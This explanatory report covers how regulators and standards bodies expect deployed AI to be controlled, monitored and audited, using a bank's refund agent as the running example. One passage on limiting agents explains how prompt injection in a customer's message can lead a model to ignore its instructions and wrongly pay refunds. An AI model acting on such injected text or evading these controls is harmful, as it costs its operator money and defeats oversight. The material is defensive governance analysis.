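# Controlling, monitoring and auditing AI systems in use: the official guidance and its gaps

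## Who publishes guidance on deployed AI and what force it has

Guidance on deployed AI includes the laws, regulators' statements, technical standards and voluntary frameworks that cover an AI system once people use it for real work. Most of it concerns three tasks. *Control* means limiting what a system can do, or reducing the harm when it fails. *Monitoring* means measuring its behaviour, performance or effects while it runs, continuously or at intervals. *Auditing* means having people who do not run the system examine it, or the way an organisation manages it, against stated criteria.

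Suppose a bank with customers in Europe and the United States puts an AI agent in its customer-service chat. An AI agent is a system built on a generative model (a model that produces text, code or other content) that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps and with little human direction. The bank's agent reads a customer's messages and account history, answers questions about fees and card charges, and can issue refunds through the bank's refund tool. Configuring the tool to reject any refund above €50 is a control. Staff are monitoring the agent if they work out each week what share of refunds broke bank policy and compare it with the share at launch. It is an audit if an outside firm pulls six months of records and checks whether the €50 limit held and whether anyone acted on the weekly figures. The bank needs more than one of these measures because a €50 limit would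 not stop ten thousand wrongful refunds of €40 each, a €400,000 loss that only monitoring would reveal.

Much of the guidance divides duties between a *provider*, which develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and supplies it under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work. If the bank buys the refund agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The company knows how the agent works, while the bank holds the records of what it did, so neither can monitor it well alone. If the bank's engineers instead build the agent on a model they rent from an AI laboratory, the bank is both provider and deployer of the agent, and the laboratory is the provider of the model only.

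### Why tests before release are not enough

The bank will have tested its agent before launch, but one passed test shows little. A generative model normally draws each piece of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a correct refusal on Monday and a refund on Tuesday. Even a large batch of tests can miss rare errors. An agent that grants a wrongful refund once in a thousand conversations has about a 5% chance of granting none in 3,000 test conversations (0.999 to the power of 3,000). At 20,000 conversations a day after launch, it would grant about 20.

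That calculation also assumes that real customers behave like the test customers, which is doubtful. Real customers write in slang, paste in other people's text, and share any phrasing that gets money out of the agent. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that a general-purpose system's capabilities depend on its context, its instructions, and the tools and other systems around it. They call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

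The system also changes after launch. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, or the bank rewrites its fee schedule or connects a new tool, the launch tests no longer describe the system in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar argument in *New Report*, its March 2026 announcement of the study NIST AI 800-4. It says monitoring after release is crucial because AI systems vary and behave unpredictably.

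### Four degrees of legal force

Whether anyone can compel the bank to do any of this depends on the kind of document.

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can fine those who break it. The main example is the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 but only partly applies so far.

Supervisory guidance sets out how a regulator expects organisations to meet their duties. It does not have the force of a statute, but a firm that ignores it may have to explain why to its inspectors. One example is US bank regulators' guidance on model risk management, which is how banks validate, monitor and govern the models they use to make decisions. Another will be the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk AI, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*.

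A technical standard is a specification that experts in a standards body agree on. Nobody has to follow one unless a contract or a law gives it effect. EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for AI providers, has had such effect since October 2026.

A voluntary framework has no legal force of its own. The best-known example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, whose 2023 version is still current, although NIST is revising it.

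A document can move between these categories. EN 18286 was an ordinary voluntary standard in July 2026, but three months later a provider could rely on it when dealing with a regulator.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, puts transparency duties on some others, and keeps its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring, or because it is a product regulated by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based.

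The bank's credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk under the Act. Its refund agent most likely is not, even though it moves money without human approval, because the Act classifies systems by purpose rather than autonomy. For the agent, the bank has to rely mainly on its supervisors' guidance and on standards and voluntary frameworks, along with ordinary consumer, payment and data-protection law.

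The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date the legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which goes by the name of the Digital Omnibus on AI. It bears the date 8 July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records its publication on 24 July and its entry into force on 27 July. The Omnibus left the Act's general date of application alone. It moved Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements that such systems must meet, and the obligations of their providers and deployers. (Article 6(5), on the Commission's own guidelines for classification, is the single exception.)

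| What applies | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The Act in general | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

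The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates for high-risk systems. The high-risk requirements therefore apply sixteen months later than originally planned for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I products. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which these requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

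Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market before the new deadline comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals (the explanatory part of the regulation) extend this to every later copy of the same type and model, provided that at least one unit was lawfully on the market in time. A vendor that starts selling a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and a reason not to redesign. The second seems more worrying, because a system may need repair.

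The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's chapter on post-market monitoring, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system throughout its lifetime, but only if the system is high-risk. This duty has formally applied since August 2026. But providers must assess their systems against requirements that start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty can have little practical effect before then.

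### The missing European standards

In the recitals, the European Union's legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: countries had been slow to set up national authorities, and the technical standards were late. The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, a provider that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply in another way, but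 must then show that it meets the requirements.

The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. That autumn they changed their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result when it goes out to national members for comment. The comments are then held for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a first edition can appear with known objections unanswered.

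One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It specifies a quality management system for AI providers, meaning the internal organisation, documentation and life-cycle procedures that Article 17 of the Act requires of them. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", which is generous, because it concerns how a provider runs its organisation. A provider could follow it and still not know how many conversations to test or what error rate to accept.

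The standards most relevant to the daily running of an AI system are still drafts. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed them in July 2026, including drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for comment only in May. By late October the Parliament's researchers still counted only one harmonised standard. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, but their documents on logging, human oversight and incident data were also unfinished in July.

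Standards for general-purpose models, the kind the bank's refund agent runs on, are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any. It points model providers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to its appearance in the Official Journal. The remaining standards have about twelve months until the Annex III duties apply, though work on them is well under way. A provider that wants to design its logging around the final text will still have little time to do it. The process has also been criticised as closed, and Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make it more open in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

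### The NIST framework

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Many organisations there, and some elsewhere, start from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). It covers all types of AI in all sectors and groups risk management into four functions.

*Govern* means building a culture and structure for managing risk. At the bank, this would include deciding who answers for the refund agent and who may switch it off. *Map* means establishing the context, such as what the agent is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means analysing and assessing those risks, for example by estimating how often the agent pays a refund it should not. *Manage* means ranking the risks and acting on them, perhaps by lowering the €50 limit or withdrawing the agent. According to an unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*,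 the four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The summary also describes a July 2024 supplement with further actions for twelve risks of generative AI, including invented facts, data privacy and information security.

Despite its structure, NIST's framework leaves much to the user. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, describes the framework as a process for managing risk rather than a fixed set of controls. The bank itself has to specify why it wants the agent, what the agent must do, whom it affects and which features of the setting matter. It also has to choose what to measure, how often to measure it, and what result requires someone to step in. Two banks could both follow the framework in good faith, with one checking every refund and the other checking fifty a month.

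NIST did not publish a new version of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2026. According to NIST's website, a revision is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would change which risks the framework names without adding any methods for measuring them.

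### Outcomes, processes and methods

Guidance can specify an outcome, a process or a method. For the refund agent, an outcome would be that its decisions stay accurate. A process would be that the bank keeps a written monitoring plan, names a person responsible for it and reviews the results at regular intervals. A method would be that two employees independently grade 400 randomly chosen refunds against the bank's policy every week, and that the agent can no longer pay refunds without approval if more than eight of the 400 violate the policy. Employees could start using the method immediately, but the outcome and the process leave nearly everything about how to check the agent undecided.

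Most of the published material specifies only outcomes and processes. The AI Act includes both. For example, it requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" but sets no sample size or error rate. EN 18286 and the NIST framework mainly describe processes.

There are decent reasons for this. The same text has to serve a credit model and a chat agent, and a prescribed method may be out of date before the next edition. In some areas nobody yet knows what the right method is. Ziosi and colleagues attribute some of the open problems in managing the risks of advanced general-purpose AI to a lack of scientific or technical consensus, and others to a poor fit with established risk management or to organisations not doing what experts already agree on. They also observe that most AI risk management standards date from before such systems and address narrow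 AI, built for a single kind of task. (They left monitoring out of their paper to keep its scope manageable.)

Still, each deployer has to invent its own method, and auditors have no common standard to judge it against. NIST lists a "lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools" among the gaps it identified from workshops with practitioners and from the research literature.

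## Listing AI systems and deciding how much control each needs

Before the bank can decide to grade 400 refunds a week, someone there has to know that the refund agent exists and judge that it needs that much checking. A large bank may run hundreds of AI systems, from fraud models to tools that summarise meetings, and it cannot watch them all equally closely. The usual procedure is to list the systems, record what each one is for and is allowed to do, assess how much harm a failure could cause and how far the system acts by itself, place it in a risk tier, and set controls for each tier.

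US banks have worked in roughly this way since 2011, when their regulators issued guidance on model risk management. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with a text that leaves out generative AI and agents. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a separate framework, mainly on those two, for its examiners, the staff who inspect banks. The example below assumes that the refund agent's bank has a US national charter and that the bank's own engineers built the agent on a rented model.

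### Making the inventory

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, April 2026) describes keeping a comprehensive record of models as common industry practice. It describes an effective inventory as one with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. It does not list the fields an inventory should contain.

The OCC's framework is a little more concrete. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's inventory may link the limits on each system to its owner, provenance, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. The refund agent's entry could name the head of customer service as its owner and give the exact version of the rented model. It could also record that the agent pays up to €50 without approval, that refunds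 are checked weekly, and who answers customers when the agent is off.

Listing uses rather than models makes sense, because the same language model might draft memos for the legal department and pay refunds in the chat, and a single entry would hide the difference. But the bank also needs to find every use of a given model quickly. The reason is what SR 26-2 calls aggregate risk, which comes from dependencies among models and from shared data, assumptions or methods. If the refund agent, the complaint sorter and the fraud-alert summariser all run on one rented model, a bad update can break all three at once, even though the risk of each looks modest on its own.

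The hardest AI systems to list are those that staff use without permission. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank has an auditable inventory of every AI tool, including unsanctioned ones. For example, an employee can paste customer complaints into a public chatbot without a purchase order. The bank can search its network traffic and expense claims for AI services, and ask its suppliers which products have gained AI features since it bought them. Neither method will find every tool, and the bank won't assign a tier or controls to tools missing from its inventory.

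### Writing down the purpose and the permitted uses

Morrison Foerster lists what a bank may document before it launches an AI system and again after any material change: what the system is and isn't for, who or what may invoke it, which data and other systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it.

The refund agent's purpose is to answer questions about fees and card charges and to refund charges that bank policy allows. Loan hardship, suspected fraud and account closures are out of scope. Logged-in customers may use the agent, but other companies' software agents may not. It can read messages and twelve months of account history, and its only action is issuing a refund of up to €50. A customer who mentions legal action goes to a person. The bank suspends the agent if wrongful refunds exceed a set rate.

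The list of excluded uses probably matters most later on. SR 26-2 advises banks that extend a model beyond its original use to consider additional analysis of the new use and to review their existing controls. An employee has to decide to give a credit model a new kind of loan, but a customer can extend the refund agent's use just by asking it about a mortgage. The bank therefore has to enforce its written exclusions in software.

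### What the model risk guidance of April 2026 covers

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the OCC's bulletin on the new guidance. According to a compliance blog, RiskTemplate (2026), the old guidance was the baseline for every model inventory and validation framework at OCC-supervised banks for fifteen years. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also matter to smaller banks with many or complex models.

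SR 26-2 describes a method for ranking models by risk. A model's *inherent risk* rises with its complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and problems in its data. Its *exposure* is how much its output influences business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. The bank judges the model's *purpose* qualitatively, ranking models higher if they serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. Exposure and purpose together determine *materiality*, and the model's overall risk depends on both its inherent risk and its materiality. A simple scorecard used to decide on $5 billion of loans can therefore need more oversight than a neural network that forecasts queues in branches.

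If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may limit its oversight to identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. More material models call for more rigorous oversight. The agencies also recommend *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to force a change.

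None of this is compulsory. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds no inventory could therefore object only by showing that its absence breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

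The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, also in a footnote (the third), because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving." A bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything excluded. Other AI remains in scope, so SR 26-2 covers the bank's credit-scoring model but not its refund agent. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules also cover the credit-scoring model but not the refund agent, though they classify systems by purpose rather than technology.

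RiskTemplate reported in April that the agencies also planned a request for information on AI model risk, a formal call for comments that often comes before new guidance. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request from late April to early June, and it may still be pending.

### Why the definition of a model fits agents badly

SR 26-2 defines a model, in short, as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit-scoring model, which fits this definition well, might estimate that each of 10,000 borrowers has a 4% chance of default. A year or two later, the bank can check whether about 400 of them defaulted. The guidance calls this comparison *outcomes analysis* and treats it as a main part of validation.

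The refund agent produces sentences and payments. No later event shows whether a €30 refund was correct, so somebody has to judge it by reading the conversation and the policy, and two careful readers may disagree. The language model does produce quantitative estimates, since it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, but the bank does not use them. A model could predict text extremely well and still refund a charge that should stand under the policy.

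The guidance also assumes that a model supplies a number and that a loan officer or another system decides what to do with it. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which may result from decisions based on model output. But when the agent calls the refund tool, its output is already the action. The bank has to ask which tools the agent can use, how much money it can move and who can stop it, and a review of assumptions and data would not answer those questions.

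The definition also leaves out deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A short script that sends supplier payments according to fixed rules is therefore not a model, even if it can move far more money than the refund agent. Deleting the third footnote would bring the refund agent into the guidance but not the script, and the agent would then be subject to validation methods designed for estimates.

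### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what US law calls artificial intelligence. The term includes ordinary systems and does not imply abilities beyond human ones. Law firms had expected such guidance. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) cited a passage on AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks in an OCC risk report as a sign that it was coming.

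The OCC's framework is guidance for examiners and sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC does not expect banks to assess their own use of super intelligence (SI) with it. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and they should adapt each examination to the bank's size and the importance of its SI use. The OCC notes that the model risk guidance already applies to other kinds of AI, so the framework is more relevant to generative systems and agents.

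Examiners should not treat AI as a risk category of its own. A wrongful refund is an operational loss whether a clerk or an AI agent pays it, and the bank should handle it under its existing rules for operational risk.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Two of the components appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
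|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What may prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval and supervision; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human approval and supervision; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
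| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep critical services going | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The most useful part is probably the principle that the OCC puts before all of these, which is that a bank could tighten its controls as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much agency it has given the system and how much humans oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

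This differs from SR 26-2, under which complexity raises a model's inherent risk. The simple agent in the OCC's example also looks very much like the payment script that SR 26-2 does not count as a model.

The OCC's emphasis on agency has a precedent from June 2024, when Michael Hsu, then its acting head, compared AI in banks with electronic trading, as the ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reported. In both cases the technology first supplies inputs to human decisions, then works beside people as a co-pilot, and finally acts as an agent. Hsu wanted banks to set clear controls between the phases. *9 seconds*, a Substack post by mhsu2112, applies the same idea to purchased systems and argues that banks should manage third-party risk according to how autonomous an agent is, whatever the vendor calls it.

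### Placing the refund agent in a tier

The OCC's document ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses into tiers and illustrative tier definitions. A bank may use its own, but it has to assess each use and combine the results whatever tiers it picks. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors from the framework that could be relevant.

The table applies the nine factors to the refund agent and the two systems in the OCC's example. Here, the simple agent sends supplier payments. The scores, from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk), and the three tiers and rules for combining scores that follow are all invented.

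| Factor | Refund agent | Rules-based payment agent | Advanced drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Customer and financial impact | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of explaining outputs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertain provenance | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Scope of permissions | 2 | 3 | 1 |
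| Interdependencies | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **2.2** | **1.4** |

The refund agent scores 3 for financial impact because of what a rare failure could cost. At the error rate assumed earlier, its 20 or so mistakes a day cost at most €1,000, which would hardly justify a 3. But if a bad update, or a phrase that spreads on social media, made it pay everyone, the loss could reach €1 million before the next morning, at 20,000 conversations a day and €50 each. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework's monitoring component likewise covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

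The way a bank combines the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. If it averages them and sets the high tier at 2.3 or above, the refund agent qualifies but the payment agent doesn't, because its simple code and known origin lower its average. Yet the payment agent handles larger sums that are harder to recover. If the bank instead uses each system's worst score, all three systems fall in the high tier, including the drafting assistant, which qualifies only because nobody can fully explain its outputs.

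A rule closer to the OCC's principle would base the tier on the worst of the first three rows, then lower it by one step if a person approves every action. The remaining factors would inform the choice of controls. Under this rule, the payment and refund agents are both in the high tier and the drafting assistant is in the low tier.

The bank can move the refund agent down by changing what it is able to do. If the refund tool stops paying once the day's total reaches €50,000, the worst day costs a twentieth of what it did. The bank might then score the impact as 2 and put the agent in the medium tier. (The cap has to sit comfortably above an ordinary day's legitimate refunds, or customers with valid claims will hit it by the afternoon.)

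Assigning tiers this way is circular, because human oversight and limited permissions help determine a system's tier, and the tier then determines how much oversight and how many limits the system needs. A bank could add a daily cap, move the agent to the medium tier, and then remove the cap because that tier doesn't require one. The simplest remedy is to record the cap in the inventory as a condition of the tier, so that removing it counts as a material change and triggers a new assessment.

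### Attaching controls to the tier

Where a failure would do more harm, the OCC suggests that a bank may need to give the system less autonomy, supervise it more directly and control it more strictly. Validation may also need to be more independent, and preparations for a breakdown more thorough. The OCC attaches no quantities to any of this. For the three example systems, the bank might choose these:

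| Control | Low: drafting assistant | Medium: refund agent with a daily cap | High: rules-based payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | No access to payment tools | €50 per refund, €50,000 per day | Approved payees only, with a limit per payment |
| Human role | The user reads every draft | Staff watch the agent and can stop it | A person approves payments above a set sum |
| Testing before launch | By the team that built it | By the team, with a second team's review | By experts outside the team |
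| Checks during use | Once a year | A sample of refunds every week | Every payment, every day |
| Fallback | Staff write their own drafts | Staff take over refunds in the chat | A manual process that staff have rehearsed |

Tiers save effort because the bank designs three sets of controls instead of three hundred, but they also put dissimilar systems under one label. Before 2008, markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from corporate debt to complicated repackagings of mortgage securities. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the shared label obscured the build-up of risk and contributed significantly to the financial crisis. The Centre also cites Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, as a case where weak or outdated categories of deposits did damage.

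A bank can easily make a similar mistake with its internal tiers, though the stakes are far smaller than with mortgage securities. The refund agent and a chatbot that explains pension products might both be in the medium tier, the agent because it can lose money and the chatbot because it can mislead people. A daily payment cap would limit the first risk but not the second. So the tier can determine how much work goes into controlling a system, but the bank should choose the particular controls based on the factors that put the system in that tier.

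### State examiners and Singapore

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and they acted on AI before the OCC did. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The material covers generative AI, which was still outside the federal model risk guidance (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). It is also relevant to financial technology companies (PYMNTS, *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

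The state material and the OCC's framework are both aids for examiners that banks can also read, and both include tiers. A banking group with a national bank and a state-chartered one could face two sets of questions about the same refund agent, and would benefit from keeping one inventory it can use to answer both.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they set out supervisory expectations for all financial institutions and all AI technologies, in proportion to risk. MAS expects institutions to have clear accountability and to identify, assess and manage AI risks throughout a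 system's life.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and capabilities take effect a year later. This order suits the five-step procedure because an institution can work out which AI systems it has and which matter before it applies controls.

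The guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and agents. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or run. The bank therefore could not answer a complaint about its refund agent in Singapore by blaming the laboratory that developed the model.

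To supplement these broad expectations, MAS published a toolkit in March 2026, developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the toolkit's handbook as central to it. By July, MAS was also working with the industry on safeguards for agents, according to *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026). Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

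| Document | Written for | Generative AI and agents | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, April 2026 | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Out of scope | No criticism for non-compliance alone |
| State examination material, September 2026 | State examiners | Covers generative AI | Shows what examiners may ask |
| MAS guidelines, October 2026 | All financial institutions in Singapore | In scope | Supervisory expectations, in phases from October 2027 |
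| OCC framework, November 2026 | OCC examiners | Main subject | No expectations for banks |

### Whether flexible guidance helps banks

The main argument for loose guidance is that AI changes faster than regulators revise their guidance. The 2011 model risk guidance stood for fifteen years, and a detailed rule for agents written even in 2024 would have described much weaker systems than banks now use. The OCC calls its framework a living document that it intends to update regularly. Loose guidance also spares small banks from procedures that only a large bank could staff. The OCC (2026) described the April revision, when announcing it, as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on institutions of all sizes.

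In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, acknowledges that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. He argues that examiners already have tools they can use to make sure AI systems operate safely.

An opinion piece in American Banker argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, and especially about agents, themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage is so high partly because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) said that federal agencies had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, and that state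 attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite, firmer approach.

The OCC's framework has answered part of this criticism. A national bank can now read which sixteen subjects an examiner may raise, and Morrison Foerster recommend the framework to banks for that insight even though it imposes no requirements. Banks must still guess how much is enough. The framework also leaves some doubt about whether they should define a separate risk appetite for SI, meaning a statement of how much such risk the board will accept. Its summary tells examiners that banks need not do so, but Morrison Foerster's account of the governance considerations includes that the board and senior management may establish one. Cautious banks will probably write the statement anyway, making an optional item customary.

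The published questions seem clearly better than no guidance, and fixed tier boundaries for agents would be premature while even MAS is still asking what to add. The guidance is weaker on what happens when a bank chooses the wrong tier. If the bank puts its uncapped refund agent in the low tier and checks it once a year, an OCC examiner may well disagree, but cannot cite either federal document as a rule the bank has broken. The examiner would have to show an unsafe practice or a violation of law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

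## Limiting what AI agents may do

A risk tier determines how much control an agent needs, and the first controls to set up are those that apply before the agent acts. When the bank's agent pays a refund, its language model writes a short structured request giving the account, charge and amount. Ordinary software then passes the request to the refund tool or rejects it. That software should check which agent sent the request, whether the agent is allowed to make it, how much the agent has already paid out that day and whether a person must approve the refund first.

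The bank could instead write the €50 limit into the model's instructions, but that would only work most of the time. A model processes its instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, and something in the message can lead it to disregard an instruction. Doing this deliberately is called prompt injection. Software that compares the amount with 50 does not have this weakness. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore advises organisations to block a forbidden tool call in software rather than tell the agent not to make it. IMDA accepts that models can be better at catching things no fixed rule can define, such as harmful content.

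The other detailed guide is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. Much of it is familiar access management, because the agencies regard AI systems as IT systems and want organisations to secure them within their existing frameworks.

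### Identity and credentials

An identity shows other systems which agent is making a request, and a credential, such as a key, certificate or token, proves that identity. If the refund agent has its own identity, the refund tool can reject requests from every other program, the records show which payments the agent made, and the bank can revoke the agent's access without affecting anyone else's.

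The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that each agent have its own keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted registry that ties it to an authorised role. The organisation should refuse any unregistered agent or key and periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and the agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call. IMDA adds that the records should show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person, so the record of each refund would identify both the agent and the customer.

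These arrangements mostly fail through old habits. If developers in a hurry run the refund agent under an employee's account, the payment records will show her name on refunds she never saw, and the agent will stop working when she leaves the bank. If they paste a key that never expires into a configuration file, anyone who obtains it can act as the agent until somebody notices. A token that expires after ten minutes would limit a thief to that time.

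In an August blog post, NIST observed that many of the identity problems with agents have "plagued identity management systems for decades". Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on the post, lists shared credentials, static tokens, over-broad roles and too many approval requests, and describes them as unfinished work. In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidance on one of these problems, the protection of tokens from misuse.

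### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The refund agent has no tool for changing an address, closing an account or moving money between accounts, so it cannot do any of those things, however badly the model handles a conversation.

Besides a short list of tools, the agent needs limits on which accounts it can open. It talks to thousands of customers a day and should see only the account of the one in the chat. If its credential opens every account, only the model's judgement prevents it from showing one customer another's bank statements. It is safer for the surrounding software to attach the logged-in customer's number to each request, so that the model cannot choose it. This fits IMDA's rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. Without such a rule, a user with few rights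 can get an agent with many rights to act for them, a pattern known as the *confused deputy*.

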